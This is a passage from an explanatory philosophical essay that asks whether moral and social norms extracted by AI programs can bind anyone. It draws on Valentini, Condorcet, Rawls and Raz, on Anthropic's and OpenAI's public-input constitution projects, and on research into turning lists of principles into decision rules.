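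The researchers then trained the program on an "Inverted World" with every norm reversed, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers were obligatory. The program judged none of the 34 moral cases correctly without the axioms, but 28 with them, and it still learned 74 of the 75 inverted conventions. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm.

The axioms worked much better for prohibitions than for duties. The program got all 27 cases that depended on a prohibition right, but only one of the seven that depended on the duty to help. If harming people is forbidden, so is every specific way of harming them, but a duty to help doesn't require every way of helping. The program therefore can't derive a duty to share from "help others". The same problem would arise with the guest norm, because offering food again is at most one way to help.

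These scores also depend on the researchers' own moral views. Olson and Forbus took the cases from psychological studies, and where the studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, they chose the label that fitted their axioms. The experiment is good evidence that axioms can protect a program from bad teachers, but it wasn't designed to test whether the axioms are right.

Olson describes the axioms as norms that people agree on but can't explain. If the agreement is what justifies them, the program again relies on what people approve. He takes seriously a related objection, that the axioms may rest on the word of whoever encoded them, much as commandments rest on God's word in some religious theories. He replies that very abstract axioms depend less on the outlook of any one society.

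Abstraction probably makes the axioms less parochial, but it also leaves more moral questions unsettled. Some Brahmans believe that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus want their program to deny that it is wrong. But these Brahmans can accept the axiom against harm. They disagree about what causes harm, and the program could reject their view only because its background knowledge doesn't include this kind of harm.

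*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) recommends a similar division of labour, but requires the principles to be justified independently. This requirement is right because neither the data nor the programmer's choice can provide that justification.

Hume's argument doesn't show that such a justification is impossible. Pigden explains the gap between "is" and "ought" by the rule that valid arguments don't add new content to their premises. The same rule keeps us from deducing facts about H2O from premises that mention only water, yet claims about H2O are still factual. His explanation is simpler than that of some philosophers, who take the gap as a sign that moral judgments only express feelings or commands. An argument from an extracted norm to what someone ought to do needs another premise, and "the majority is always right" is a bad choice. More modest candidates appeal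 to convention, evidence, consent or reflection, and each needs its own defence.

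## What could make an extracted norm binding?

When the Italian philosopher Laura Valentini lived in Britain, she felt obliged to queue for the bus, although Italians don't queue at bus stops. She queued because that was how the British wanted things done, even though she did not think pushing in would be unfair. If she was right to feel obliged, a group's acceptance of a norm can sometimes be a reason to follow it, and a newcomer could use an accurate program to find such reasons.

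### Norms that people share

Many reasons for doing what a norm requires have little to do with the norm itself. *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (Valentini, 2024) lists three familiar principles: we should not put others at risk of harm, we should honour their legitimate expectations, and we should not free ride on their cooperation. Drivers in Delhi should keep to the left because otherwise they risk hitting somebody. A host there should offer food again if the guests are counting on a second offer and will go hungry without it. These principles can serve as bridge premises, and they are far easier to defend than "the majority is always right". In the host's case, the extracted norm supplies the fact that guests expect a second offer, and the principle about expectations makes that fact a reason to offer again.

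Some philosophers think a norm gives people reason to comply only because of the expectations or risks attached to it, a position Valentini calls the deflationary view. If a waiter knows that a certain customer never tips, the customer disappoints nobody by leaving without tipping, so that reason to tip disappears. Valentini thinks this view misses something. She feels she should take her shoes off in a Hindu temple even if they are new and have never touched the street. In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, she also imagines a family at a campsite who use their neighbour's barbecue while he is out, then clean it and put it back. He loses nothing and never finds out, but the family still seems to have wronged him. A norm that allowed harmless borrowing would have been just as acceptable, so she concludes that the wrong lies in breaking the norm that people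 actually have.

She explains this by arguing that we owe respect to other people's commitments if they are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them is not too burdensome. On her account, a group has a norm when enough members believe that people ought to act in a certain way and firmly intend this to be the standard for everyone. They must keep that intention even when following the norm is somewhat inconvenient, so villagers who want a queue only when they are near the front do not have a queuing norm. Breaking a real norm disregards these people's commitments, which is a reason not to break it, though other reasons can outweigh this one.

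The guest norm could meet all three conditions, but the sentence NormSage wrote does not establish that it does. A second offer is permissible and takes little effort, and many hosts in Delhi may be proud of the custom. However, Valentini excludes commitments that result from coercion or brainwashing, so the behaviour of a woman who presses food on guests only because her in-laws would otherwise punish her is not evidence of an authentic commitment. Hosts might also keep up the custom because each wrongly thinks the others believe in it, as happened with the landlords and unmarried couples. Valentini would call such a norm an illusion. A few lines of film dialogue can't rule out either possibility, but a researcher could ask hosts privately whether they would be glad to see the custom go.

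In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, Nieswandt (2024) doubts that other people's commitments create duties. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing nothing but the national flag and would like passers-by to stand to attention. The wish is sincere, permissible and easy to satisfy, yet she sees no duty to do so. She accepts that conventions can create duties, but objects that Valentini's theory gives a private conviction the same standing as a shared one, and so can't explain what the convention adds.

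A defender could accept that the neighbour creates a duty, but a very weak one, like a duty to walk around a stranger's sandcastle. This reply works better for manners than for law. A weak obligation seems about right for a second helping, but Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, objects that the moral requirements Valentini can derive are "strikingly weak", while the obligation to obey the law seems much stronger.

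Nieswandt's other objection concerns the word "permissible". Valentini holds that a baker need not let a racist apprentice refuse to serve customers from ethnic minorities, because the apprentice's commitment, however sincere, denies that people have equal moral status. Nieswandt replies that the belief in equality then decides the case and respect for commitments contributes nothing. She is right about this case. Valentini assumes that valid moral principles don't depend on which norms people accept, and she says that a slave society's rules are publicly accepted but not valid.

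Convention cannot explain what is wrong with cruelty. If a group approves of cruelty, its commitment is impermissible and gives nobody a reason to act on it. Even if the group condemns cruelty, that condemnation isn't what makes cruelty wrong. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood separates moral from conventional judgments by the role that social practices play in grounding them. To explain why visitors should take their shoes off in a temple, we must eventually mention what worshippers do and expect, but the dog's pain is enough to explain why we shouldn't kick it.

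A practice can also matter indirectly. According to a Jotwell review of Southwood's paper, a judgment can still be moral if the practice only creates the conditions under which a moral principle applies. For example, a gesture may be insulting only because of local custom, but the objection to insulting people doesn't depend on that custom. Extracted norms could be very useful in such cases. A visitor who already wants to avoid insulting anyone could use them to learn which gestures people take as insults.

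### Many judges

Even if cruelty is wrong whatever people think, their judgments might be evidence of that. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how a large group can be much more reliable than its members. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each judge has the same probability *p* of choosing the right answer, and the judges are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

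With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.55, this comes to 0.166 + 0.408, or about 57%. For 101 judges, we add up the probabilities of every result from 51 correct votes to 101:

Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 51 to 101

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. The same calculation works for judges who are right only 45% of the time.

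| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 55% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Language models learn from the writing of far more than 1,001 people. If most of those people are even slightly more likely to be right than wrong on moral questions, a norm that nearly all of them accept is probably correct. Their agreement that an act is wrong would be good evidence that it is, but would not make it wrong. The bridge premise would be that people are right more often than not about questions of this kind.

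Talat and colleagues reject the comparison between moral judgment and estimation. They discuss a contest, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean of their guesses came very close to the true figure. Those guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, but morality has no single verifiable answer, so they call it a category error to treat the two alike. They add that the average judgment often reflects the majority or the status quo. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model that learned from local judgments could inherit the prejudice.

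The objection could mean that moral questions have no right answers, or only that we can't check the answers empirically. The first reading fits badly with the Roma example, because Talat and colleagues consider the discrimination unethical even where most people accept it, and the majority can be mistaken only if there is a right answer. The second reading alone seriously weakens the argument from Condorcet. His theorem doesn't require scales, but without them we can't tell which column of the table applies. A vote of 56 to 45 is just as likely from judges who are usually wrong as from judges who are usually right. More votes would make us more confident in the majority's answer, even if the judges were usually wrong and had chosen the wrong one.

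We can sometimes guess which column is more likely. People judge badly when they stand to gain, have heard only one side or have learned to despise those affected. Many white Americans asked about interracial marriage in the 1950s had learned to despise black people. By contrast, a group of hosts and guests asked whether it is unkind to let a shy guest go hungry has no obvious source of bias. But these assessments require moral and psychological judgment that did not come from the vote.

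The independence requirement also causes problems when judges share prejudices. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on questions that don't touch the group's prejudices, and 40% of the time on questions that do. If the two kinds of question are equally common, each judge is right 55% of the time overall. A majority of 101 such judges will almost always be right on the first kind of question, but only about 2% of the time on the second. Overall, the majority is right about 51% of the time, which is less often than a single judge.

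Copying has a milder effect. Suppose that on half of all questions everyone repeats the answer of the same teacher, who is right 55% of the time. On the other half, they judge independently with the same accuracy. A majority of 101 judges is then right about 70% of the time. Adding more judges can never raise this above about 78%, because on half of the questions they all still repeat the teacher's answer.

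The sources that extraction programs rely on are probably far from independent. Crowd workers from one country share much of their upbringing, and different language models make similar mistakes. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people whose interests and traditions differ. If employers and employees in several countries with different religions all think it is wrong to withhold wages for finished work, a shared bias is a less likely explanation.

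Averaging raises a separate problem when people disagree. Half of a city may think a good host offers again after a guest declines, and the other half that a good host accepts the first refusal. A researcher should record both opinions, but a host can't follow both, and a half-hearted second offer might satisfy neither side. Talat and colleagues would leave such disagreements to debate. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that what everyone believes in one age can seem obviously absurd in a later one. Opponents of slavery began as dissenters, and a program that averaged the opinions of their time would have treated their views as noise.

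### Asking the public

Talat and colleagues call a moral model built from collected judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities without giving anyone a chance to take part. The workers who wrote rules of thumb for *Social Chemistry 101* were not voting on how a chatbot should behave. Two AI companies have since asked members of the public that question directly.

The case for following principles chosen by the public rests on the fairness of the procedure, so it does not require the public to be right. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that designers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, chosen through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than for the true moral theory. Friends who can't agree on where to eat may accept a vote,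 and the losers then have a reason to go along, even though the vote doesn't show which restaurant is better. The bridge premise here is that people should abide by the result of a fair procedure in which they had a say.

#### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project and members of the public to draft a constitution, a list of written principles for training a model. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the two organisations asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the country by age, gender, income and geography, but the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI after many participants in a pilot had submitted off-topic statements.

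Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding new ones. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

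Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement scores 0.70 if everyone in one group and 70% of the other agree with it, and 0.74 if 86% of both groups agree. When the groups are the same size, overall support is almost equal, at 85% and 86%, but only the second statement would have made it into the constitution, because the cut-off was about 0.72. The method therefore gives some protection to a minority that objects.

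The researchers chose that cut-off so that the new constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them for training. For example, three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became a single principle for choosing between responses. Anthropic estimated that about half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution also appeared in its own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

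Anthropic trained one small test model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The first showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. At the time, Claude itself still relied on a constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated.

The search for agreement also left the hardest question open. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included in the constitution, so it gives a model no guidance from the public for cases where the two values conflict.

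#### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a broader but less direct exercise, described in its *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant looked at between five and twenty prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave.

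Models then did much of the work. One model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and tested which would bring the model rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also drafted changes after reading what people had written, and noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

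OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and set aside the rest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) now allows political content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, lists this as one of the adopted changes. It also lists two popular requests that OpenAI did not adopt at that stage: more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. Under the Spec, the assistant should still refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

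OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about political content. Participants had considered one prompt at a time, and nobody can see the danger of mass manipulation in a single letter. But the decision also shows that the public's role was advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control" of AI, which is generous given that the company can decline the public's advice.

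*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows that criteria people favour can be lost when models summarise such advice. Hitzig and colleagues collected about 15,000 criteria for good replies, many written by the same participants, and used language models and human reviewers to reduce them to at most four compatible criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants who rated the criteria favoured both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short list includes neither, although it tells the assistant to challenge the stereotype. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

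#### What the procedures can justify

The main weakness of both projects is that the organisers made decisions that could change the result, and the participants couldn't overrule them. The organisers had to choose the sample, the prompts, the cut-off and the final wording. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals. It lists this as a limitation, along with the concern that a largely automated process may not have enough legitimacy.

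Every procedure involves such choices. Parliaments have drafting committees too, and Anthropic published its choices in detail so that others could criticise them. Asking 1,000 people is also more democratic than asking only employees. The companies therefore have good reason to keep asking. But the participants had no power over Anthropic or OpenAI comparable to voters' power to remove a parliament. The procedures would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if participants could approve the final text or force the company to reconsider a refusal.

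Even a perfect procedure would bind only some people. A company that promises to follow rules the public has chosen has a reason to keep its promise, but that promise doesn't give a host in Delhi a reason to follow the rules at dinner. The guest norm has no support of this kind, since nobody in Delhi took part in a procedure to adopt it.

### Reflection

The philosopher John Rawls described a way of using moral judgments as evidence without treating them as final. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are calm, informed and confident, and do not stand to gain from the answer. People then look for general principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible after reflection. They continue until the principles and judgments fit together, a state Rawls calls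 reflective equilibrium. A new case or argument can still reopen the question.

An extracted norm could enter this process as a judgment for someone to consider. Imagine a visitor who believes that we should respect what people say they want, and then reads that good hosts in India offer food again after a refusal. This conflicts with her principle, so she revises it when she learns that guests often refuse once out of politeness. She now believes that we should respect what people want, allowing for how they customarily express it. Testing this on other cases, she sees that it would be dangerous if it encouraged anyone to discount a refusal of sex or press wine on a recovering alcoholic, so she limits it to cases where a mistaken second offer does little harm and the other person can easily refuse again.

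By the end, she has a reason to offer food twice and some idea of when not to. The extracted norm helped by drawing her attention to a case her original principle handled badly. It would have been just as useful if she had rejected it.

Richard Brandt, another philosopher, objected that this method may only make our prejudices consistent. If the judgments we start from have no credibility, making them consistent will not give them any. A slaveholder, for example, could presumably make his principles and judgments agree. Rawls's conditions help to some extent because they exclude judgments a person stands to gain from, such as a slaveholder's views about slavery. Defenders add that people should test their views against rival moral theories and the strongest arguments for them. A sufficiently stubborn slaveholder might still keep his views after doing this. But the problem is not specific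 to Rawls's method, because every method of moral reasoning has to start from some judgments, including the method of someone who condemns the slaveholder.

Extracted norms satisfy Rawls's conditions only in part. The workers who wrote rules of thumb for *Social Chemistry 101* were judging strangers' problems, so they usually had nothing to gain. But they were doing small paid tasks, and nobody asked them to defend a rule or to reconsider it a week later. Researchers could ask workers to do both and record which rules they withdrew. The catalogue would be smaller, but it would be a better starting point for reflection.

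In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose including this kind of information in how AI systems represent values. They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, with what people value. Like Spizzirri, they object that records of preferences do not distinguish a value from an addiction or a response to social pressure. These records also omit people's reasons. A ranking can show that a person prefers honesty, but not that she values it because it makes trust possible.

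They raise similar concerns about values written as plain text, including the constitutions and specifications that AI companies use, because nothing in the text's structure supports reliable reasoning about new cases. The same criticism applies to one-sentence norms. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. For the guest norm, this might mean adding that a second offer lets a shy guest accept without embarrassment. A program with that information could work out that the norm does not apply to a guest who has just said he is fasting.

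Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish changes in values that people endorse on reflection, after reconsidering what is important, from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. A model that included people's reasons could represent the shift from accepting slavery to rejecting it as progress, whereas a record of preferences shows it as just another change of taste.

This would make extracted norms much better material for reflection, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. They would separate values from fads and addictions partly by asking what most people would recognise as legitimate values, which brings back the appeal to majority opinion at an earlier stage. The test is meant only to identify what counts as a value, and they deliberately leave open which values a person or community should endorse. Family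 honour, for which people have done terrible things, would presumably pass.

A person also has to do the reflecting. A program can suggest cases, point out inconsistencies and report what others concluded. But if it does all the revising and then presents a result, the user has no reason to accept that result except that the program produced it.

### Raz's test

Deferring to someone can still be sensible. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher of law Joseph Raz argues that one person normally has authority over another if following his directives will help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than weighing those reasons herself would. A patient, for example, already has reason to get well. If she will recover more reliably by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by working out her own, the doctor's instruction has authority for her, and she should follow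 it instead of counting it as one more consideration to weigh.

The guest norm can pass this test for some people. A foreigner giving a dinner in Delhi already has reason to feed her guests and avoid embarrassing them. Suppose her own impression of whether a guest wants a second offer is right in 11 cases out of 20, and following the norm would give the right result in 16. She would then serve her guests better by following the norm. These numbers are invented. The real ones would depend on how accurately the program describes Delhi, and current models often lack that kind of local knowledge.

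The same norm would have no authority over a host who grew up in Delhi and reads her guests correctly 19 times out of 20. It would also lose its authority over the foreigner whenever she knows something it leaves out, such as that a guest is diabetic and has already firmly refused dessert. Raz's account allows for this, because authority can extend to some people and questions but not others.

Calling this the authority of a norm is complicated. Raz thought that an authoritative directive must at least be presented as somebody's view of how people should behave, but a program can print a view that no one holds. The foreigner relies on the program as she might rely on a guidebook, for information about her guests. Her obligations to them come from her own reasons for looking after them and perhaps, if Valentini is right, from their commitment to the custom.

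A contested moral norm is much less likely to pass Raz's test. Suppose a program reads thousands of conversations between relatives and extracts the norm that it is wrong to move an ageing parent into a care home. A woman in Delhi looks after her father, who has dementia and has started to wander out at night. She has reasons to keep him safe, to respect what he wanted when he was well, and to keep the job that supports her children. To apply the test, we would have to know whether people who follow the norm act better on such reasons than people who decide for themselves. Those who accept the norm and those who reject it disagree about how much each reason counts, so they would also disagree about which group acted better, and no later discovery would settle the question in the way that learning the guest had been hungry could.

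The number of people who accept the norm may not help her either, because many of them might be sons who expect a sister to do the caring and so share the same bias. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide as well as possible. Whom to marry is a plausible example, and how to care for a parent may be another.

She could still use an accurate program to learn how her relatives are likely to react or what other families regretted. If it shows that most of her neighbours would disapprove, she has reason to talk to her father's sisters before the move, but at most a weak reason to keep him at home.

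## What does a list of norms lack that an ethical system has?

Suppose the woman in Delhi does move her father into a care home. Most evenings he asks whether he is going home tomorrow. The answer is no, and hearing it makes him cry, though he forgets it by breakfast. A catalogue of norms could include both that people should not lie and that they should protect a loved one's feelings. Her neighbours may accept both norms, so the catalogue may be accurate, but she still won't know what to say to him.

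To turn such a list into an ethical system, somebody has to add at least five things:

1. Scope, meaning the people and situations that a norm covers. "Do not lie" might or might not cover a nod that lets her father believe what he likes.
2. Exceptions, meaning cases within that scope where the norm does not hold. Almost everyone exempts bluffing at cards.
3. Priority, which settles what gives way when two norms conflict.
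4. Force, which distinguishes a requirement from something that is merely nice to do. Honesty may be a duty and sparing his feelings only a kindness, or the other way round.
5. Revision, meaning who may change a norm and on what grounds. If her father stops trusting her because a nurse has told him the truth, she has a reason to reconsider the lie.

Some datasets record part of what an ethical system adds to a list of norms. *Social Chemistry 101* labels how much cultural pressure people feel, and *Cultural Compass* labels where a norm applies. But the pressure labels don't measure how much is at stake, since many families put more pressure on someone for missing a wedding than for lying. NormSage's filters test each norm separately, so the program doesn't check whether two norms conflict.

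### Testing a list for conflicts and gaps

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin devised a way to find such problems. As Navarro and Rodríguez explain in *Legal Indeterminacy* (2014), the method starts with a question about one action in a range of situations. In the original example, someone has acquired land from a person who did not own it, and the question is when the new holder must give it back. One then divides the situations by the facts that matter and works out what the norms require in each.

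In *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, Ratti and Rodríguez call a set of norms consistent if it never attaches incompatible consequences to the same facts, and complete if it attaches some consequence to every combination of relevant facts.

The daughter must decide whether to tell her father that he is staying. Her decision depends on whether he has asked and whether the truth would hurt him, which it might not, since on some days he likes the place. We assume he notices when she changes the subject, so once he asks, she must either tell him or lie.

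| Has he asked? | Would the truth hurt? | "Do not lie" | "Protect a loved one's feelings" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Tell him | No requirement | Tell him |
| Yes | Yes | Tell him | Don't tell him | Conflict |
| No | No | No requirement | No requirement | Gap |
| No | Yes | No requirement | Don't tell him | Don't tell him |

The list fails both tests, though it still gives her an answer in two of the four cases.

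*Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) describes a classification by H. Hamner Hill under which this conflict would be a collision, meaning that the norms are logically compatible, unlike "lie" and "do not lie", but get in each other's way. A program that only compared the two sentences could easily miss the conflict, because it depends on facts about the father. Hill reserves the term "competition" for conflicts between norms from different systems, such as the Indian and American norms about second offers at the table in Ohio.

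It is risky to fill a gap in a list of norms by assuming that whatever the list does not forbid is permitted. Ratti and Rodríguez point out that "permitted" could mean either that no norm in the set forbids an action or that some norm in the set allows it. *Mind the (Legal) Gap* credits Alchourrón and Bulygin with showing that the assumption cannot guarantee a complete legal system. The assumption is even riskier with an extracted catalogue, where a norm may be missing because it was so familiar that nobody stated it.

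A list of norms can easily be made consistent by deleting some of them. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), a decision maker selects norms from a larger network, and the selection counts as "sound" if it contains no conflicts or redundancies. The daughter could remove her conflict by deleting the norm about feelings, but then nothing on the list would discourage her from announcing the bad news unasked. The shorter list would also misdescribe her neighbours, who hold both norms. Even a set of norms that covers every case without conflict can be terrible, such as "Lie whenever it suits you, and otherwise tell the truth."

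Real legal systems have gaps and conflicts too. Vergara explains in *Ciencia jurídica y sistemas normativos* (2015) that Alchourrón and Bulygin regarded completeness and consistency as ideals. But unlike a catalogue of norms, a legal system has judges who must reach a decision and rules about how they should do it.

### Ranking and weighing

One way to resolve a conflict between two norms is to decide which is stronger. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) argues that a legal code can contain both an obligation to do something and a permission not to do it, but a person cannot actually have both. It therefore cautions against concluding that either holds until we know which norm prevails.

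Even a full ranking of norms may not determine what to do. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) examines three procedures for applying ranked norms, called greedy, reduction and optimization, which can give three different results. Suppose the daughter is planning a lunch and accepts three norms, from weakest to strongest: invite her father, serve wine, and serve no wine if he is there, because of his medication.

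With the greedy procedure, she repeatedly acts on the strongest norm that applies so far. She settles on wine, then invites her father, and so breaks the most important norm. With optimization, she works down the ranking, keeping each norm that fits with those above it. She keeps the ban and the wine, so her father stays at the care home. With reduction, she looks for a plan that still follows from the ranking once she accounts for the norms that the plan itself triggers. Her father comes and nobody drinks. This is surely the best lunch, but the ranking alone did not determine it.

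Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, weigh considerations instead of ranking them. They had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations, which they took from queries to the Delphi demo, and trained a smaller model on the results. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Sorensen and colleagues mainly want to show people such considerations, but they also give a formula for reaching a verdict on an action *a*:

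V(*a*) = Σ R(*v*|*a*) × V(*v*|*a*)

For each value *v*, R is its relevance to the action, and V(*v*|*a*) is positive if the value supports the action and negative if it opposes it. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a V of −1, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a V of +1. The total is −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1, a narrow verdict against lying. If the model also lists kindness, with a relevance of 0.5 and a V of +1, the total becomes +0.4 and the verdict changes to permit the lie.

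These numbers are invented, but the program can count overlapping values twice. It removes near-duplicates, yet for honking ten times at another driver, it lists courtesy, respect for others and a duty to be a considerate driver separately. Relevance is also different from importance. The model learned relevance from the values GPT-4 had listed for each situation, and its scores correlate only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who find a value relevant. Users can see how each value contributed to the verdict and can set a value's weight to zero, but someone still has to decide how much honesty should count.

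### Extracting a whole list at once

Inverse Constitutional AI produces a list of principles and also tests how well a model can make decisions with it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from records in which somebody compared two replies to the same prompt and chose the better one. They look for the list of at most *n* principles that best enables a language model to reproduce those choices:

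maximise agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*

Here *c* is the list and |*c*| the number of principles in it, *p*ₒ stands for the original choices, and *p*ₘ(*c*) for the choices a model makes when it has the list in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which they match. The program searches for a good list in five steps:

1. Generation. A language model sees a pair of replies and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
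2. Clustering. The program groups principles with similar meanings, because different pairs often lead to nearly the same one.
3. Subsampling. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. Testing. A model applies each of these principles to the pairs, and either votes for one of the replies or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. Filtering. The program drops principles that do not help to reproduce the choices, along with those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

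A principle with 28 correct votes and 12 incorrect ones would score 16. The ranking therefore reflects how many choices a principle helps predict, which has little to do with its importance. A preference for numbered lists could rank near the top because it applies so often. The last step would remove a principle against helping someone poison a relative unless it applied to at least a tenth of the pairs.

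Findeis and colleagues also tested the method on reversed data. They took 648 pairs from AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between replies, and flipped every label so that the rejected reply counted as the preferred one. The program extracted principles from half of the pairs, and a model used them to predict the labels of the other half. The model matched 61% of the flipped labels with these principles, compared with 34% when it used its default judgment of which reply was better. In a smaller run, with 65 pairs for extraction and 65 for testing, the figures were 66% and 27%. The program did well by its own measure even though the principles it extracted were opposed to the original preferences.

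The score measures how well the extracted principles fit the data, not whether they are good. A program that extracts the principles of a cruel group can score as high as one that extracts those of a kind group, or higher if the cruel group is more predictable.

Findeis and colleagues extract principles from people's choices between responses, and one of their main uses for the method is to detect bias. In two large datasets, they found that favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the choices to which it applied. This is useful to know about the raters, but nobody would adopt the principle as writing advice. They also warn that the principles only correlate with people's choices, so the raters may have had other reasons, and that several lists of principles may fit the same data equally well.

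### Who applies the list?

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026) argues that a list of this kind is "not yet an executable decision rule". The paper divides the work into three roles. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator decides which of two replies each principle favours, or that the principle does not apply. The executor turns the principles and the annotator's judgements into a single choice.

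Imagine that the daughter asks a chatbot what to tell her father. Reply A recommends telling him the truth gently, and reply B recommends a comforting lie. The annotator applies four principles, whose accuracy is the share of past choices they got right when they applied:

| Principle | Accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Select the more honest response | 72% | A |
| Select the response that shows more concern for feelings | 64% | B |
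| Select the response with more practical steps | 61% | B |
| Select the response with correct arithmetic | 80% | Does not apply |

An executor that takes a majority vote chooses B, by two votes to one. An executor that takes a priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies, so it chooses A. The accuracy figures are invented, but Clifford and colleagues tested both voting rules. Both executors used the same principles and the same votes, and nothing in the list favours either rule.

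The usual executor is a language model that reads the list and picks a reply. Across three datasets and six models, Clifford and colleagues found that this executor and a majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs on average. Executors that chose at random would agree on half, so the list constrains the outcome, but the choice of executor still changed the result for more than a quarter of the pairs. This disagreement shows how much the list leaves undecided, but not that either executor was wrong.

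Clifford and colleagues then refined the principles by discarding weak ones early and having a model rewrite others based on where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement rose to 78.4%, but the margins of error, about four points either way, overlap. Many of the refined principles contain an "unless" clause. For example, one favours following numerical limits precisely, unless this makes the reply inaccurate or omits something essential. The rewriting added exceptions, which are one of the five things a bare list lacks.

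With the original principles, the model judge also matched people's choices more often than the majority vote (64.5% to 60.7%). Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge was making up for vague or missing principles with its own preferences. If so, someone who read and approved the whole list would not have seen everything that decided the cases. After refinement, the difference shrank to about one percentage point.

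The other two roles, annotator and discoverer, also cause problems. When two annotator models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured only 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when the same model repeated the task. Refinement raised agreement between models only to 73.0%. As discoverers, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini produced very different lists from the same conversations. One emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concern, while the other included inviting the user to elaborate and giving advice on cash flow. Yet the lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices, so their fit gives almost no reason to prefer one as the account of what the raters valued.

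Much of this data concerns what makes a chatbot's reply good, and moral norms may be easier or harder to apply. But the lack of an executor is a problem for any list, even one the public adopted through a fair procedure. People who approve twenty principles one at a time have not yet agreed on what to do when the principles conflict.

### Required or merely nice

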